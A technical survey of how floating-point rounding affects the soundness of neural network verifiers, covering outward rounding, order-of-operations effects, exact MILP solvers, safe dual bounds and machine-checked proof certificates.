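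The bound is usually pessimistic, because it assumes that all rounding errors push the sum in the same direction. Beuzeville and colleagues also analyse a probabilistic version that replaces n with a multiple of √n, so 784 becomes a multiple of 28. This version assumes that each error is zero on average, whatever the earlier errors were. It may predict a network's accuracy better, but it can't support a rigorous proof, because the error has a small probability of exceeding the bound.

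### Which tools control rounding?

A verifier that uses intervals or linear bounds can still be unsound if it ignores rounding error. For example, an interval program that rounds to nearest computes 2^54 + 1 as [2^54, 2^54]. Subtracting 2^54 then gives [0, 0], which excludes the true value of 1. Such a program could produce a false proof, just as a MILP solver can. Müller and colleagues note that the CROWN-IBP program they compared with GPUPoly isn't sound under floating-point arithmetic, although it builds on interval bounds.

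The following tools do account for rounding, at least in some configurations.

| Tool | Hardware | Treatment of rounding |
|---|---|---|
| ReluVal | CPU | Rounds intervals and symbolic intervals outward, in 32-bit arithmetic |
| DeepZ | CPU | Sound for floating-point arithmetic, according to its developers |
| DeepPoly | CPU | Sound for floating-point arithmetic, according to Müller and colleagues |
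| GPUPoly | Graphics processor | Uses interval coefficients with outward rounding |
| PyRAT | CPU | Rounds every operation outward in its sound mode |
| PyRAT | Graphics processor | Has no control over rounding |
| JET | Graphics processor | Uses intervals with outward rounding |

ReluVal multiplies matrices with OpenBLAS, a standard library, and rounds newly calculated bounds outward. Moving a finished dot product one representable number outward doesn't necessarily cover the rounding errors from hundreds of operations inside it. To guarantee its bounds, ReluVal would have to run the library in the right rounding mode or add an error bound like the one above. The ReluVal paper doesn't explain which of these the program does, if either.

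GPUPoly has its own matrix multiplication because the standard libraries don't support outward rounding. According to Murray, who examined the code, GPUPoly chooses the rounding direction for each interval operation with instructions in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. It also moves every product one representable number further out, to allow for rounding errors when the network itself runs.

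PyRAT is rigorous only on a CPU with its sound mode on. Lemesle and colleagues state that this mode is not available on graphics processors and that users can switch it off for a faster analysis. The graphics version relies on PyTorch, which gives programs no control over the rounding mode. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes PyRAT as using graphics processors for larger ReLU networks and mentions floating-point soundness, but it omits the restriction to CPUs that *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023) included. A user who needs a rigorous result therefore needs to know which hardware and settings produced it.

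*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) presents JET, the newest of these tools, as a solver for equations and inequalities over real numbers. JET searches for a counterexample and uses each constraint in both directions. For example, from x = y + z, it bounds x using y and z, and y using x and z.

In the running example, this can prove that y stays below 2.75 without cutting the square. A counterexample would need ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≥ 2.75. Each term is at most 2, so each must be at least 0.75, which means x1 + x2 ≥ 0.75 and x1 - x2 ≥ 0.75. Since x1 is at most 1, x2 must lie in [-0.25, 0.25]. Then z1 and z2 are each at most 1.25, and y is at most 2.5, so there is no counterexample.

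Each of these steps removes part of the region, and a rounding error could make it remove a real counterexample too. JET prevents this by rounding every new interval outward. It also rounds the width of each box up, so it leaves a box undecided only when the true width is within the chosen limit, which was 10^-6 in Tsao and Talbot's tests.

### What rounding control costs

On most CPUs, the rounding mode is a processor setting, and changing it typically takes longer than an addition. A program that switched modes for every lower and upper bound could spend much of its time switching. It can avoid this by storing -l instead of the lower bound l for each interval. Rounding -l up is the same as rounding l down, so the program can leave the processor in upward mode throughout.

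The program can also process a whole layer at a time. With the centre-and-radius rule, it calculates W·c + b once rounding down and once rounding up, then |W|·r rounding up. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications instead of two, but only two changes of rounding mode per layer. The library must use the chosen mode in all its threads, and the compiler must not move calculations from one mode to the other.

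Nvidia's graphics processors avoid the delay of switching rounding modes because each instruction can specify its own rounding direction. Müller and colleagues report that rounding control still doubles GPUPoly's memory use and more than doubles its floating-point operations. Even so, GPUPoly ran at least 190 times faster than the CPU version of DeepPoly, with equally tight bounds.

Outward rounding can also make some proofs fail, because it widens the bounds. The number of failures depends strongly on the number format. ReluVal's developers found 32-bit arithmetic precise enough for the small collision avoidance networks. When Murray tested GPUPoly on five image classifiers, the 32-bit version verified almost nothing on four of them, because the widening accumulated during back-substitution. In the 64-bit version, even the extra widening of every product changed no results.

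## Does the proof hold for the network as it runs?

Most verifiers prove properties of the function that the network's weights define on real numbers, where the order of additions makes no difference. Users, however, rely on the deployed program, which usually runs in 32-bit or lower precision and adds up each neuron's products in an order that depends on the software library or the chip.

Outward rounding always encloses the function's exact output, but it encloses the program's output only if the verifier and the program use the same operations in the same order and in compatible number formats. Otherwise, a property proved for the function can be false for the program.

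### Order and precision

Suppose a neuron adds 2^54, -2^54 and 1. An interval program that computes (2^54 - 2^54) + 1 makes no rounding errors and returns [1, 1]. A deployed network that computes (2^54 + 1) - 2^54 in 64-bit arithmetic returns 0. The interval program would prove that the output is above 0.5, but the deployed network would always violate this property.

The table below gives further examples from Zombori. In it, ω is a large number such as 2^53, where the next representable number is 2 higher. The symbol p is the 64-bit number just below 1, and q is the one just above 1. Each row lists the terms in the order the computer adds them.

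| Terms | Exact sum | Interval result | 64-bit result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω, -ω, p | p | [p, 1] | p |
| p, ω, -ω | p | [0, 2] | 0 |
| ω, -ω, q | q | [1, q] | q |
| q, ω, -ω | q | [0, 2] | 2 |
| ω, then p repeated M times, then -ω | M·p | [0, 2M] | 0 |

Within each row, the interval contains the floating-point result. It can miss the network's result when the verifier computes the sum as in one row and the network as in another. For example, the first row's interval excludes the second row's result of 0, although both rows have the same exact sum. In the last row, rounding removes every small term, so with M = 1,000 the program returns 0 when the exact sum is almost 1,000.

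A difference in precision can have the same effect. For (2^24 + 1) - 2^24, a 64-bit interval program returns [1, 1], but a 32-bit network that performs the operations in the same order returns 0. The enclosure argument requires the ends of each interval to be representable in the network's own format, because otherwise rounding can carry a result past them. A 32-bit interval program therefore covers a 64-bit network with the same order of operations, but a 64-bit one may not cover a 32-bit network. This is a problem for verifiers such as GPUPoly, which needed 64-bit arithmetic to get useful bounds on most of the networks in the previous section's comparison.

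Affine arithmetic can give invalid bounds even when the verifier uses the same operation order and number format as the network. Let a lie in [-2^54, 2^54], and suppose the network computes (a + 1) - a. The affine form of a is 2^54·e1, so the form of a + 1 is 1 + 2^54·e1, and subtracting a leaves exactly 1. But the program returns 0 at a = 2^54, because it rounds a + 1 to 2^54. The verifier made no rounding error of its own, so it added no noise symbol and cancelled the a terms exactly. Plain intervals would have given a very wide but valid result. Methods based on back-substitution have the same weakness as affine arithmetic, since they also combine terms before computing a range.

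Users often can't tell which order a network will use. According to Zombori, the order of a matrix multiplication can change with the graphics processor, its settings, its current load and the number of inputs in a batch. *TAO* (2025), a proposal for checking neural network computations performed by someone else, also lists merging several operations into one and differences between schedulers as causes. Trying every order is infeasible because the number of possible orders grows from three for a sum of three numbers to more than 34 million for a sum of ten.

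### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues base their critique of current verifiers on this distinction. They treat the deployed network as the network together with its execution environment, which includes the number format and the order of operations. The environment may be stochastic, so the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. A verifier is theoretically sound if it rigorously bounds the full-precision output, and practically sound if it bounds every output that the deployed network can produce. They accept that theoretically sound verifiers exist for some classes of network, but argue that bounding the full-precision output is the wrong goal.

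They prove that interval analysis and its variants, the methods that currently provide theoretical soundness, don't guarantee practical soundness. Even without a programming error, a verifier can enclose the exact result and still exclude the result the network computes when it runs, as the examples above show.

Szász and colleagues then tested several well-known verifiers on networks built to mislead them, and every verifier was vulnerable. These networks detect features of their environment, such as the order or precision of the operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. A verifier that analyses the full-precision function, or calculates in a different environment from the deployed network, can therefore miss behaviour that appears after deployment.

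These networks were built to cause false proofs, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary networks cause them, but one false proof is enough to refute a claim of soundness.

### Exact arithmetic in the verifier is not enough

Murray separates the two sources of rounding error by examining a verifier that makes no rounding errors itself, Tobler and colleagues' certifier. It uses exact rational arithmetic and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the highest score's lead over another score can change as the input changes. If the lead at an image is greater than L·ε for every other label, no change to the image of Euclidean length ε or less can alter the label.

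The certifier calculates L from the weights for all inputs at once, so L is usually too large, but this overestimate does not always absorb the network's rounding errors. Murray tested three 32-bit image classifiers and found counterexamples for all of them, stopping at 30 for each. They occurred only at tiny radii, from about 4 × 10^-8 to 2 × 10^-6. When the same classifiers ran in 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 4 × 10^-4 and 9 × 10^-3.

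At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary images with 8-bit pixel values found no false certificates. A false certificate there would require rounding errors larger than the combined slack from the image's lead and the overestimate in L, and the errors in these classifiers were too small.

This supports Zombori's judgement that the problem should be rare in networks nobody has tampered with, because the overestimation in interval bounds is typically larger than the network's errors. However, the verifier never checks this, and branch and bound removes much of the overestimation, especially with affine bounds. A proof with a narrow margin may then leave little room for the network's errors.

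Murray also altered the weights of the three classifiers so that rounding errors grew by about six orders of magnitude while the Lipschitz constants stayed the same. The altered digit classifier labelled 98.33% of test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The exact certifier certified 9,549 of its 10,000 test images at the standard radius, and the search found counterexamples for 24 of them. For the other two classifiers, the search refuted 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) of the certificates. The search could miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

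### Fixing the order

The simplest remedy is to specify every operation and its order, and require both the interval program and the deployed network to follow that specification. With plain intervals and compatible formats, the enclosure theorem covers the network's output. For affine arithmetic, the verifier must also add the network's rounding errors explicitly.

Zombori warns that a fixed order makes networks slower, because fast matrix libraries adapt the order to the hardware and the task. According to *TAO*, reproducible libraries reduce performance considerably and take considerable engineering effort. The paper also mentions FPRev, a tool that reconstructs the order of additions on a given system. A verifier could copy that order, but the proof would no longer apply if a software update, a new processor or a different batch size changed the order.

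Another way to fix the order of operations is to verify the program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) analyses the network's floating-point code with general software verifiers. The analysis then accounts for the number format and the order of operations, provided that the compiler preserves them. The resulting problem is hard to solve because of its size, and many runs on a benchmark of 912 tasks timed out. Some runs also produced wrong verdicts, so analysing the code itself does not guarantee a correct result.

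### Covering every order at once

The previous section's bound for dot products holds for every order of summation, so the verifier doesn't need the order the network uses. The bound applies to the network's rounding errors as well as the verifier's. For a neuron with n inputs, the error is at most γ = n·u/(1 - n·u) times the sum of the absolute values of the products, where u is the unit roundoff of the network's format, even if the verifier uses a more precise one. The interval program widens each neuron's interval by the largest value of this bound, plus allowances for the bias and for very small numbers, so the interval contains every result the neuron can produce. The ReLU adds no rounding, so the next layer starts from valid intervals and the same argument applies to each layer through to the output. An affine program can add the same amount as a new noise symbol for each neuron. Both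 programs must first rule out overflow.

Beuzeville and colleagues prove that the computed output is the exact output of a network with slightly different weights. This is a backward error bound, since it expresses the rounding error as a change in the weights. For a ReLU layer with n inputs, no weight changes by more than the fraction γ of its magnitude. A verifier could therefore replace each weight w with the interval from w - γ·|w| to w + γ·|w| and verify all these networks together. In 64-bit arithmetic, this would widen the result for 2^54, -2^54 and 1 from [1, 1] to about [-11, 13], which includes the program's answer of 0.

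The method works less well with smooth activation functions. For tanh, Beuzeville and colleagues replace n in the formula with n + ℓ/κ, where ℓ is the function's rounding error in units of u and κ is its relative sensitivity to its input. They measured ℓ as 2. At z = 5, tanh is almost flat and κ is about 0.0009, so the extra term is about 2,200. The output error is still tiny, but only a large change in the weights can account for it. Adding the error directly to the activation's output would work better in a verifier.

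A forward error bound limits the difference in the output. Beuzeville and colleagues obtain one by multiplying the backward bound by the network's condition number, which measures how strongly small relative changes affect the output. This relation holds only to first order, meaning it ignores products of small errors. It is useful for predicting accuracy, but a rigorous proof would also need a bound on those products.

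For the running example, a rigorous forward bound is easy to calculate by hand. Each first-layer neuron performs one rounded addition. Their exact outputs add up to at most 2, so together they contribute an error of at most 2u. The last addition contributes at most 2u + 2u², which gives a total of

4u + 2u²

The rounding allowance is about 2.4 × 10^-7 in 32-bit arithmetic and 0.002 in 16-bit arithmetic. To prove that the 16-bit network stays below 2.75, the verifier needs an upper bound on the exact output below about 2.748, which two affine boxes provide. It can't prove y < 2.001 this way, however small the boxes are, because the exact maximum is 2 and adding the allowance gives about 2.002.

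Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is computationally much harder to achieve than theoretical soundness. The bounds above are quick to calculate because they assume the worst rounding error in every operation, but they may leave a true property unproved. They therefore don't contradict Szász and colleagues' claim if the goal is a tight result. The bounds also assume that the network computes ordinary dot products. Some libraries speed up convolutions with different formulas, which need their own error analysis.

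### A margin for the whole network

Murray turns this error analysis into a complete certification method. For each layer, the method calculates a number D that limits the distance between the deployed network's outputs and the exact ones, at every input in the region. Leaving out small terms for biases and tiny numbers, the rule is

new D = (‖W‖ + k·‖|W|‖)·D + k·‖|W|‖·r

where ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen a vector, ‖|W|‖ is the same quantity after removing all minus signs, r limits the length of the layer's exact input vector, and k is about (n + 1)·u. The first term carries earlier errors through the layer. The second adds the layer's own rounding error. D starts at zero because the network receives its input exactly.

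The last layer gives two error limits for the lead between two scores, E_centre at the original image and E_region for the whole region. The method certifies the image if

computed lead - L·ε - E_centre - E_region > 0

for every competing label. The first error term is needed to get from the computed lead at the image to the exact lead there. Subtracting L·ε then gives a lower limit on the exact lead anywhere in the region, and the second error term leads back to the deployed network. Before using the error formula on a layer, the method also checks that no calculation in that layer can overflow.

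The same allowance could work with branch and bound. If a rigorous verifier has proved a lower bound on the exact lead over the region, it only has to subtract E_region and check that the result is positive. It doesn't need E_centre because the proof doesn't start from a computed lead.

Murray tested the method on networks that run in 32-bit arithmetic. The table shows the percentage of test inputs certified with no allowance for the network's rounding, with the standard allowance, and with an allowance tightened by measurements. HIGGS is a particle physics task with 28 inputs, and the two EMNIST tasks involve handwritten characters.

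| Task | Radius | No allowance | Standard allowance | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The rounding allowance has little effect except on CIFAR-10. The 62-class EMNIST network has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network, so size doesn't explain the difference. The error limit grows with the length of the input vector, which is 29.2 for CIFAR-10 and 10.6 for EMNIST, while the radius to certify is smaller for CIFAR-10. As a result, the average allowance is 1.09 times the average L·ε on CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times on EMNIST.

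Before deployment, the method runs the same network in 64-bit arithmetic and measures how far the 32-bit values are from the 64-bit ones at the original image. It then adds the much smaller error limit for the 64-bit run. It also uses the measured lengths of the layers' output vectors to tighten r. The rest of the region still needs a proven bound because nobody can measure every input in it.

Certification takes a few milliseconds per input, and the method rejected every false certificate Murray had found. It certified nothing on the altered classifiers at the standard radii. It also certified nothing in 16-bit arithmetic. The first layer of the CIFAR-10 network has 3,072 inputs, so with u = 2^-11, n·u is 1.5 and the program does not process the network.

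Murray compared the method with GPUPoly on the five image networks. GPUPoly certified fewer inputs on four of them and about as many on the fifth, even when its analysis ran in 64-bit arithmetic and allowed for less than the full 32-bit rounding error. But these networks had been trained for certification with Lipschitz constants, which favours Murray's method. The result doesn't show that Murray's method would do better on networks trained for interval bounds.

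Murray checked the theory behind the guarantee with the Rocq proof assistant, but only for one sequential order of additions. The extension to all orders relies on a standard result from numerical analysis. The Python program that issues the certificates is not formally verified, and it handles only ReLU networks without convolutional layers.

### Networks that calculate with integers

Quantised networks store their weights and intermediate values as integers of limited size. Integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as no sum overflows. The product of two signed 8-bit integers is at most 16,384 in magnitude, so a neuron with 784 inputs has a sum of at most about 12.8 million, which fits easily in a 32-bit integer.

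Quantised networks still round, but they do so at specified points. After adding up the products, a typical layer divides the sum s by a power of two, 2^k, and rounds the result down to an integer q. A MILP can describe this step exactly with the constraints

2^k·q ≤ s ≤ 2^k·q + 2^k - 1

*An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, by Mistry, Saha and Biswas, presents an encoding that follows the deployed network's arithmetic bit by bit. On most of the paper's benchmarks, the encoding solved significantly more problems than SMT solvers that work directly on the bits. On problems both could solve, it took about a tenth of the time.

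Quantisation changes the network, so a proof for the original weights doesn't carry over to the quantised ones, and the quantised network may be less accurate. The rounding steps also add integer variables to the problem. An exact encoding matches the deployed network, but a floating-point MILP solver can still make errors while solving the problem.

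## Can MILP verification be made rigorous?

A MILP verifier can be rigorous even if it uses a floating-point solver, as long as it checks every step the proof depends on with exact or outward-rounded arithmetic. This is practical because checking a bound takes far less work than finding one. Methods for doing this differ in what they check and how much time they add.

### Exact solvers

An exact solver stores numbers as fractions of integers of any length, so it never rounds. These integers can become very long, and solving every LP relaxation this way would take too much time. SCIP, an open-source MILP solver, therefore does most of its search in floating-point arithmetic and uses fractions only where necessary. Version 10.0 is the first release with this exact mode, according to Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*. It works as follows:

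1. SCIP reads the problem as fractions, so 0.1 becomes exactly 1/10, and simplifies it in exact arithmetic.
2. For each subproblem in its branch and bound search, it solves the LP relaxation in floating-point arithmetic.
3. It turns the approximate solution into a guaranteed bound, using outward rounding.
4. If this fails, for example because a variable has no finite bounds, it solves the linear program again in exact arithmetic.
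5. When it finds a promising candidate solution, it rounds and fixes the integer variables and solves for the others exactly.

SCIP also calls the exact LP solver when doing so tends to save time overall, for example when a bound is close to the value needed to discard a subproblem. Unlike Gurobi, SCIP allows no tolerances in the final answer.

Hojny and colleagues compared the exact mode with two floating-point versions of SCIP on a standard collection of MILPs, with a two-hour time limit. One version used the default settings, and the other lacked every feature that the exact mode doesn't support. The table covers the 350 runs that at least one version finished. The last two columns are averages over the 153 runs that all three finished.

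| Version | Runs finished | Time | Subproblems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 161 | 798 s | 8,463 |
| Floating-point, reduced | 235 | 223 s | 3,322 |
| Floating-point, default | 342 | 118 s | 1,273 |

Hojny and colleagues estimate that exact solving takes three to four times as long as inexact solving with the same features, and about ten times as long as default SCIP, though the factor varies widely between problems. Their test problems are general MILPs, so the slowdown on neural networks could be quite different. MIPVerify's users would also be switching from Gurobi, which is generally faster than SCIP.

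An exact solver would defeat the attack by Zombori and colleagues if the verifier also computed the neuron bounds l and u with that solver or another rigorous method. The result would still hold only for the network as a function on real numbers, so a proof for the deployed program must also allow for that program's rounding errors.

### Safe bounds from an approximate solution

The calculation in step 3 also works with other solvers. Arnold Neumaier and Oleg Shcherbina described this approach in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming* (2004). Later work on exact solvers, including *A Computational Status Update for Exact Rational Mixed Integer Programming* (2021), cites their paper.

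Suppose a linear program maximises c·x subject to the constraints A·x ≤ b, and each variable xi lies in a known interval [li, ui]. Choose a multiplier λj ≥ 0 for each constraint. Multiplying the constraints by these numbers and adding them up gives

λ·(A·x) ≤ λ·b

The combined left side usually doesn't match the objective exactly. Let ri be the difference between the coefficients of xi in the objective c·x and in λ·(A·x). Then

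c·x = λ·(A·x) + r·x ≤ λ·b + r·x

Since xi lies in [li, ui], the term ri·xi is at most the larger of ri·li and ri·ui. Therefore

c·x ≤ λ·b + max(r1·l1, r1·u1) + ... + max(rn·ln, rn·un)

This holds for any nonnegative multipliers, and the multiplier of an equation can have either sign. LP solvers normally return near-optimal multipliers as the solution of the dual problem. The program replaces any negative multipliers of inequalities with zero, evaluates r and the right-hand side in interval arithmetic with outward rounding, and takes the upper end as the bound. A solver error can make this bound loose but never invalid.

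The running example provides a case with two variables. Interval arithmetic puts y in [0, 4], and adding the upper lines for the two ReLUs gives y - x1 ≤ 2, with x1 in [-1, 1]. The maximum of y in this linear program is 3. With a single multiplier λ, the coefficient left over is λ for x1 and 1 - λ for y, so the bound is

2·λ + λ·1 + max(0, 4·(1 - λ))

| λ | Bound on y |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3.5 |
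| 0.99 | 3.01 |
| 1 | 3 |
| 1.01 | 3.03 |

The optimal multiplier is 1, and a multiplier of 0 gives the interval bound. If the solver returned 0.99 and the program ignored the leftover coefficient of y, the computed bound would be 2.97, below the maximum of the linear program.

The bound usually loosens very little. If 5,000 variables each have a leftover coefficient of 10^-9 and lie between -100 and 100, the leftover terms loosen the bound by at most 0.0005. The method needs a finite interval for every variable with a nonzero leftover coefficient. In a neural network, interval arithmetic provides these intervals, and binary variables lie in [0, 1] by definition.

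The same formula can confirm that a subproblem has no solution. With c = 0, the left side is 0, so a negative right side is a contradiction. The multipliers then form a Farkas certificate. By the Farkas lemma, such multipliers exist whenever a system of linear constraints has no solution.

A proof needs a safe bound or a Farkas certificate for every subproblem the search discards. Commercial MILP solvers normally report only the final result, so the verifier would have to run branch and bound itself and use the solver only for the linear programs. It would then lose the solver's built-in cuts and splitting rules unless it replaced them with safe versions. The bounds l and u in the constraints must also be valid, which the verifier can ensure by applying the same formula to each linear program that computes them.

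It is unclear whether any established network verifier applies Neumaier and Shcherbina's method to its solver's results. According to Zombori, MIPVerify doesn't account for rounding errors when it builds or solves its models. PyRAT tightens bounds with multiples of constraints, on a principle similar to Neumaier and Shcherbina's, but it does so without a solver. The most direct proposal, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), uses a program to check dual bounds and Farkas certificates in rational arithmetic before the verifier uses them. The time per check grows linearly with the number of nonzero coefficients and the length of the fractions.

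### Proofs checked by a separate program

A verifier can also write down its whole proof for another program to check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier because it doesn't have to search for the proof. It can catch programming errors as well as rounding errors.

In *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) extended Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, to produce proofs. Like a MILP solver, Marabou solves linear programs and splits on the signs of unstable neurons, but without binary variables. Its proof is a tree in which each branching point is a split and each leaf contains evidence that its case is impossible.

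In their example, the inputs are x1 in [2, 3] and x2 in [-1, 1]. The network computes z1 = x1 - x2 and h1 = ReLU(z1), then z2 = -2·h1, and outputs ReLU(z2). To prove that the output can never lie between 0.25 and 0.5, the tree needs three leaves:

- **First neuron off.** Here z1 ≤ 0. The equation for z1 can be written as -x1 + x2 + z1 = 0, but its left side is at most -2 + 1 + 0 = -1.
- **First neuron on, second off.** The output is 0, which is below 0.25.
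- **Both neurons on.** Here h1 = z1 and z2 ≥ 0. Combining the equations gives -2·x1 + 2·x2 - z2 = 0, but the left side is at most -4 + 2 - 0 = -2.

For the first and last leaves, Marabou stores only the multipliers for the equations. The checker combines the equations and finds the largest value of the left side over the variables' intervals, as in the test for impossible subproblems above. It must also confirm that every split covers both signs of a neuron and that any tighter bounds follow from a permitted rule.

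Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 verification problems for aircraft collision avoidance networks. Marabou reported that the property held in 113 of them, and the proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. The checker rejected 77 leaves, in 16 of the 113 proofs. The SMT solver cvc5 then confirmed, within 20 seconds per leaf, that all 77 cases were impossible, so Marabou's conclusions about these leaves were right even though its evidence was wrong.

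Writing the proofs increased Marabou's running time by 5.7% on average, and checking them usually took less time than the original verification. However, Isac and colleagues had switched off the bound-tightening methods that could not yet produce proofs, so the slowdown compared with the full verifier may be larger. The proofs also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the proof begins.

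Marabou's checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point arithmetic, according to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). It performs no divisions, which makes large errors less likely, but a leaf it accepts is still not rigorously proved. The 77 leaves it rejected may even have the stronger guarantee, since SMT solvers typically use sound arithmetic.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues solved this problem in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) with Imarabou, a checker that uses exact arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, a programming language and theorem prover, and used Imandra to prove that any leaf the checker accepts is impossible. They also proved that splitting on a ReLU covers all cases and that Marabou's eight rules for tightening bounds are valid. They left proving the whole program correct to future work.

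Exact checking was slow. On 90 problems from a robot navigation network, Marabou took about 0.92 seconds to find and write the proofs. Its own checker took about 0.05 seconds per proof on average, while Imarabou took about 106 seconds, roughly 2,000 times as long. Desmartin and colleagues believe much of the difference comes from data structures they chose to make Imarabou easier to verify, so a faster version may be possible.

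Proofs can also become very large, because their size depends heavily on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025). Isac and colleagues note that a method for writing short proofs of every true property would settle whether NP equals coNP, a major open question in complexity theory. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) shows that the proof at each leaf can stay small, because a contradiction between linear constraints in d dimensions needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers. A checker can verify the contradiction in exact arithmetic even if the solver that found it is unreliable.

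SCIP's exact mode can write a similar proof for a MILP. Each step of the proof adds up multiples of known inequalities, rounds a bound on an integer expression, or combines the results of two cases that cover all possibilities. Hojny and colleagues report that writing and checking the proof take no longer than solving the problem. One of the available checkers has been formally verified. As with Marabou, the proof does not cover the initial simplification of the problem. A separate method can certify that simplification for problems with only binary variables and integer data, but it does not apply to an ordinary MILP encoding of a ReLU network, which also has continuous variables.

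### Combining intervals with a floating-point solver

A verifier can depend less on the solver without replacing it. If the verifier computes l and u for every neuron in interval arithmetic with outward rounding, the constraints are valid and it never wrongly removes a neuron. Only the final search then depends on floating-point results. But these intervals are usually wider than the bounds from linear programs, which slows the final search.

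However, Tsao and Talbot warn that tools with outward-rounded bounds may lose their floating-point soundness when they use a MILP solver for the final, complete search. To be rigorous, such a tool still needs an exact solver or a safe bound for each discarded subproblem.

Zombori examines how far the results can be improved with an ordinary solver. He proposes recalculating the solver's optimum in interval arithmetic and widening the result by the estimated error. Large numbers can cancel without widening an interval, so he also gives every constant a minimal width, such as the smallest positive number the format can represent. Outward rounding then widens each large constant's interval to at least the spacing between neighbouring representable numbers near that constant.

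For ω - ω + 1, the sum behind the attack on MIPVerify, the widened result is

[1 - 2·ε(ω), 1 + 2·ε(ω)]

where ε(ω) is the gap to the next representable number. For ω = 2^54, the gap is 4 and the interval is [-7, 9] instead of [1, 1], so it includes the 0 that a program may return. Zombori estimates that for constants of average size, this adds an error of only about 10^-13 in 64-bit arithmetic and 10^-4 in 32-bit arithmetic.

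This only reduces the problem. In the earlier example with 2^53, -2^53 and a thousand terms just below 1, if the interval program cancels the large numbers first, the widened result is roughly 1,000 ± 4. A network can return 0, which is still outside that interval.

Correcting the optimum afterwards also can't restore a solution that the solver has already excluded. Zombori therefore proposes loosening each constraint by an estimated rounding error δ before the search. A neuron's equation z = w·x + b becomes two inequalities,

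w·x + b - δ ≤ z ≤ w·x + b + δ

and the ReLU constraints, now with x as the neuron's output, become

- x ≥ z - δ
- x ≥ 0
- x ≤ u·a + δ
- x ≤ z - l·(1 - a) + δ

Each constraint has its own δ, which depends on the ranges of its variables. The estimate also allows for the solver's integer tolerance by letting the variable a fall slightly outside [0, 1]. The constraint x ≥ 0 doesn't change because checking it requires no calculation.

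Zombori presents the widening as a heuristic because he had no proven method for bounding the error over every order of operations. The standard error bound for dot products covers every order of additions and could supply a valid δ for a neuron's weighted sum. The solver could still make other errors, for example when solving a linear program or adding a cut. Zombori acknowledges that a valid error bound would not guarantee the solver's optimum on a network designed to mislead it. He recommends that verifiers not certify a network when they detect warning signs, such as model parameters around 10^17.

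He also reduced the number of optimisations needed to determine whether a neuron is stable. When interval arithmetic can't determine a neuron's sign, MIPVerify first computes its upper bound and then, if that is positive, its lower bound. Zombori first runs the network on one input and records every z. If a neuron's z is positive for that input, the neuron can't always be off, so only the lower bound can show that it is stable. If z is negative, only the upper bound can. In the running example, the input x1 = 1, x2 = 0 makes both z1 and z2 equal to 1, so the verifier would only have to compute their lower bounds.

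This takes one optimisation per neuron instead of up to two. For an unstable neuron, the other bound remains the interval bound, which is valid but may be loose. If both bounds must be tight for the final search, unstable neurons still require two optimisations. A rounding error in the test run cannot make the bounds invalid, because the run only determines which bound the verifier computes.

Zombori tested these ideas by rewriting the essential parts of MIPVerify and running several versions on the unaltered digit classifier from his group's attack, using the first 100 test images. The rounding correction in these versions was simpler than the one described above. It loosened every constraint by a fixed relative amount and widened l and u by a heuristic estimate.

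| Version | Faster stability test | Rounding correction | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MIPVerify | No | No | Fastest |
| Rewritten MIPVerify | No | No | About twice the original |
| Rewritten MIPVerify | No | Yes | About the same as without the correction |
| Rewritten MIPVerify | Yes | No | Between the original and the basic rewrite |
| Rewritten MIPVerify | Yes | Yes | About the same as without the correction |

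The stability test made the rewritten program consistently faster, and the rounding correction added almost nothing to the running time. The original program was still faster than every new version because its code was better optimised. Zombori expects that adding his stability test to the original would speed it up too.

The version with both changes still could not reliably find the hidden counterexamples in the altered classifier. However, it returned "possibly adversarial" for all of the first 100 test images, whereas MIPVerify had passed most of the test set as safe. This result means that the solver reported a counterexample, but the network classified the reported input correctly. Only 9 of the 100 reported inputs were more than 0.05 away from the original image, the distance needed to reach the altered behaviour. Zombori finds it promising that even a simple correction can give some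 warning of a hidden problem. The practical value of these warnings also depends on how often the same program raises false alarms on unaltered networks, which this test did not measure.

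## Which networks can rigorous branch and bound verify in practice?

The published evidence for rigorous branch and bound comes from small networks, most with few inputs or a single hidden layer. Faster verifiers have handled networks with tens of thousands of neurons, but few account for their own rounding errors.

### The Szeged group's interval verifiers

The University of Szeged group that fooled MIPVerify also develops verifiers based on interval arithmetic. Csendes, Balogh and colleagues presented the first results at the International Conference on Applied Informatics in 2020. They looked for adversarial example free zones, sets of inputs around an image that contain no counterexample. According to Szász and Bánhelyi, their program bounded the outputs with plain interval arithmetic, so it didn't use affine forms. Csendes returned to the task and to the dependency problem in *Interval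 Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks* (2024). He writes that few researchers have attempted such proofs because they are challenging.

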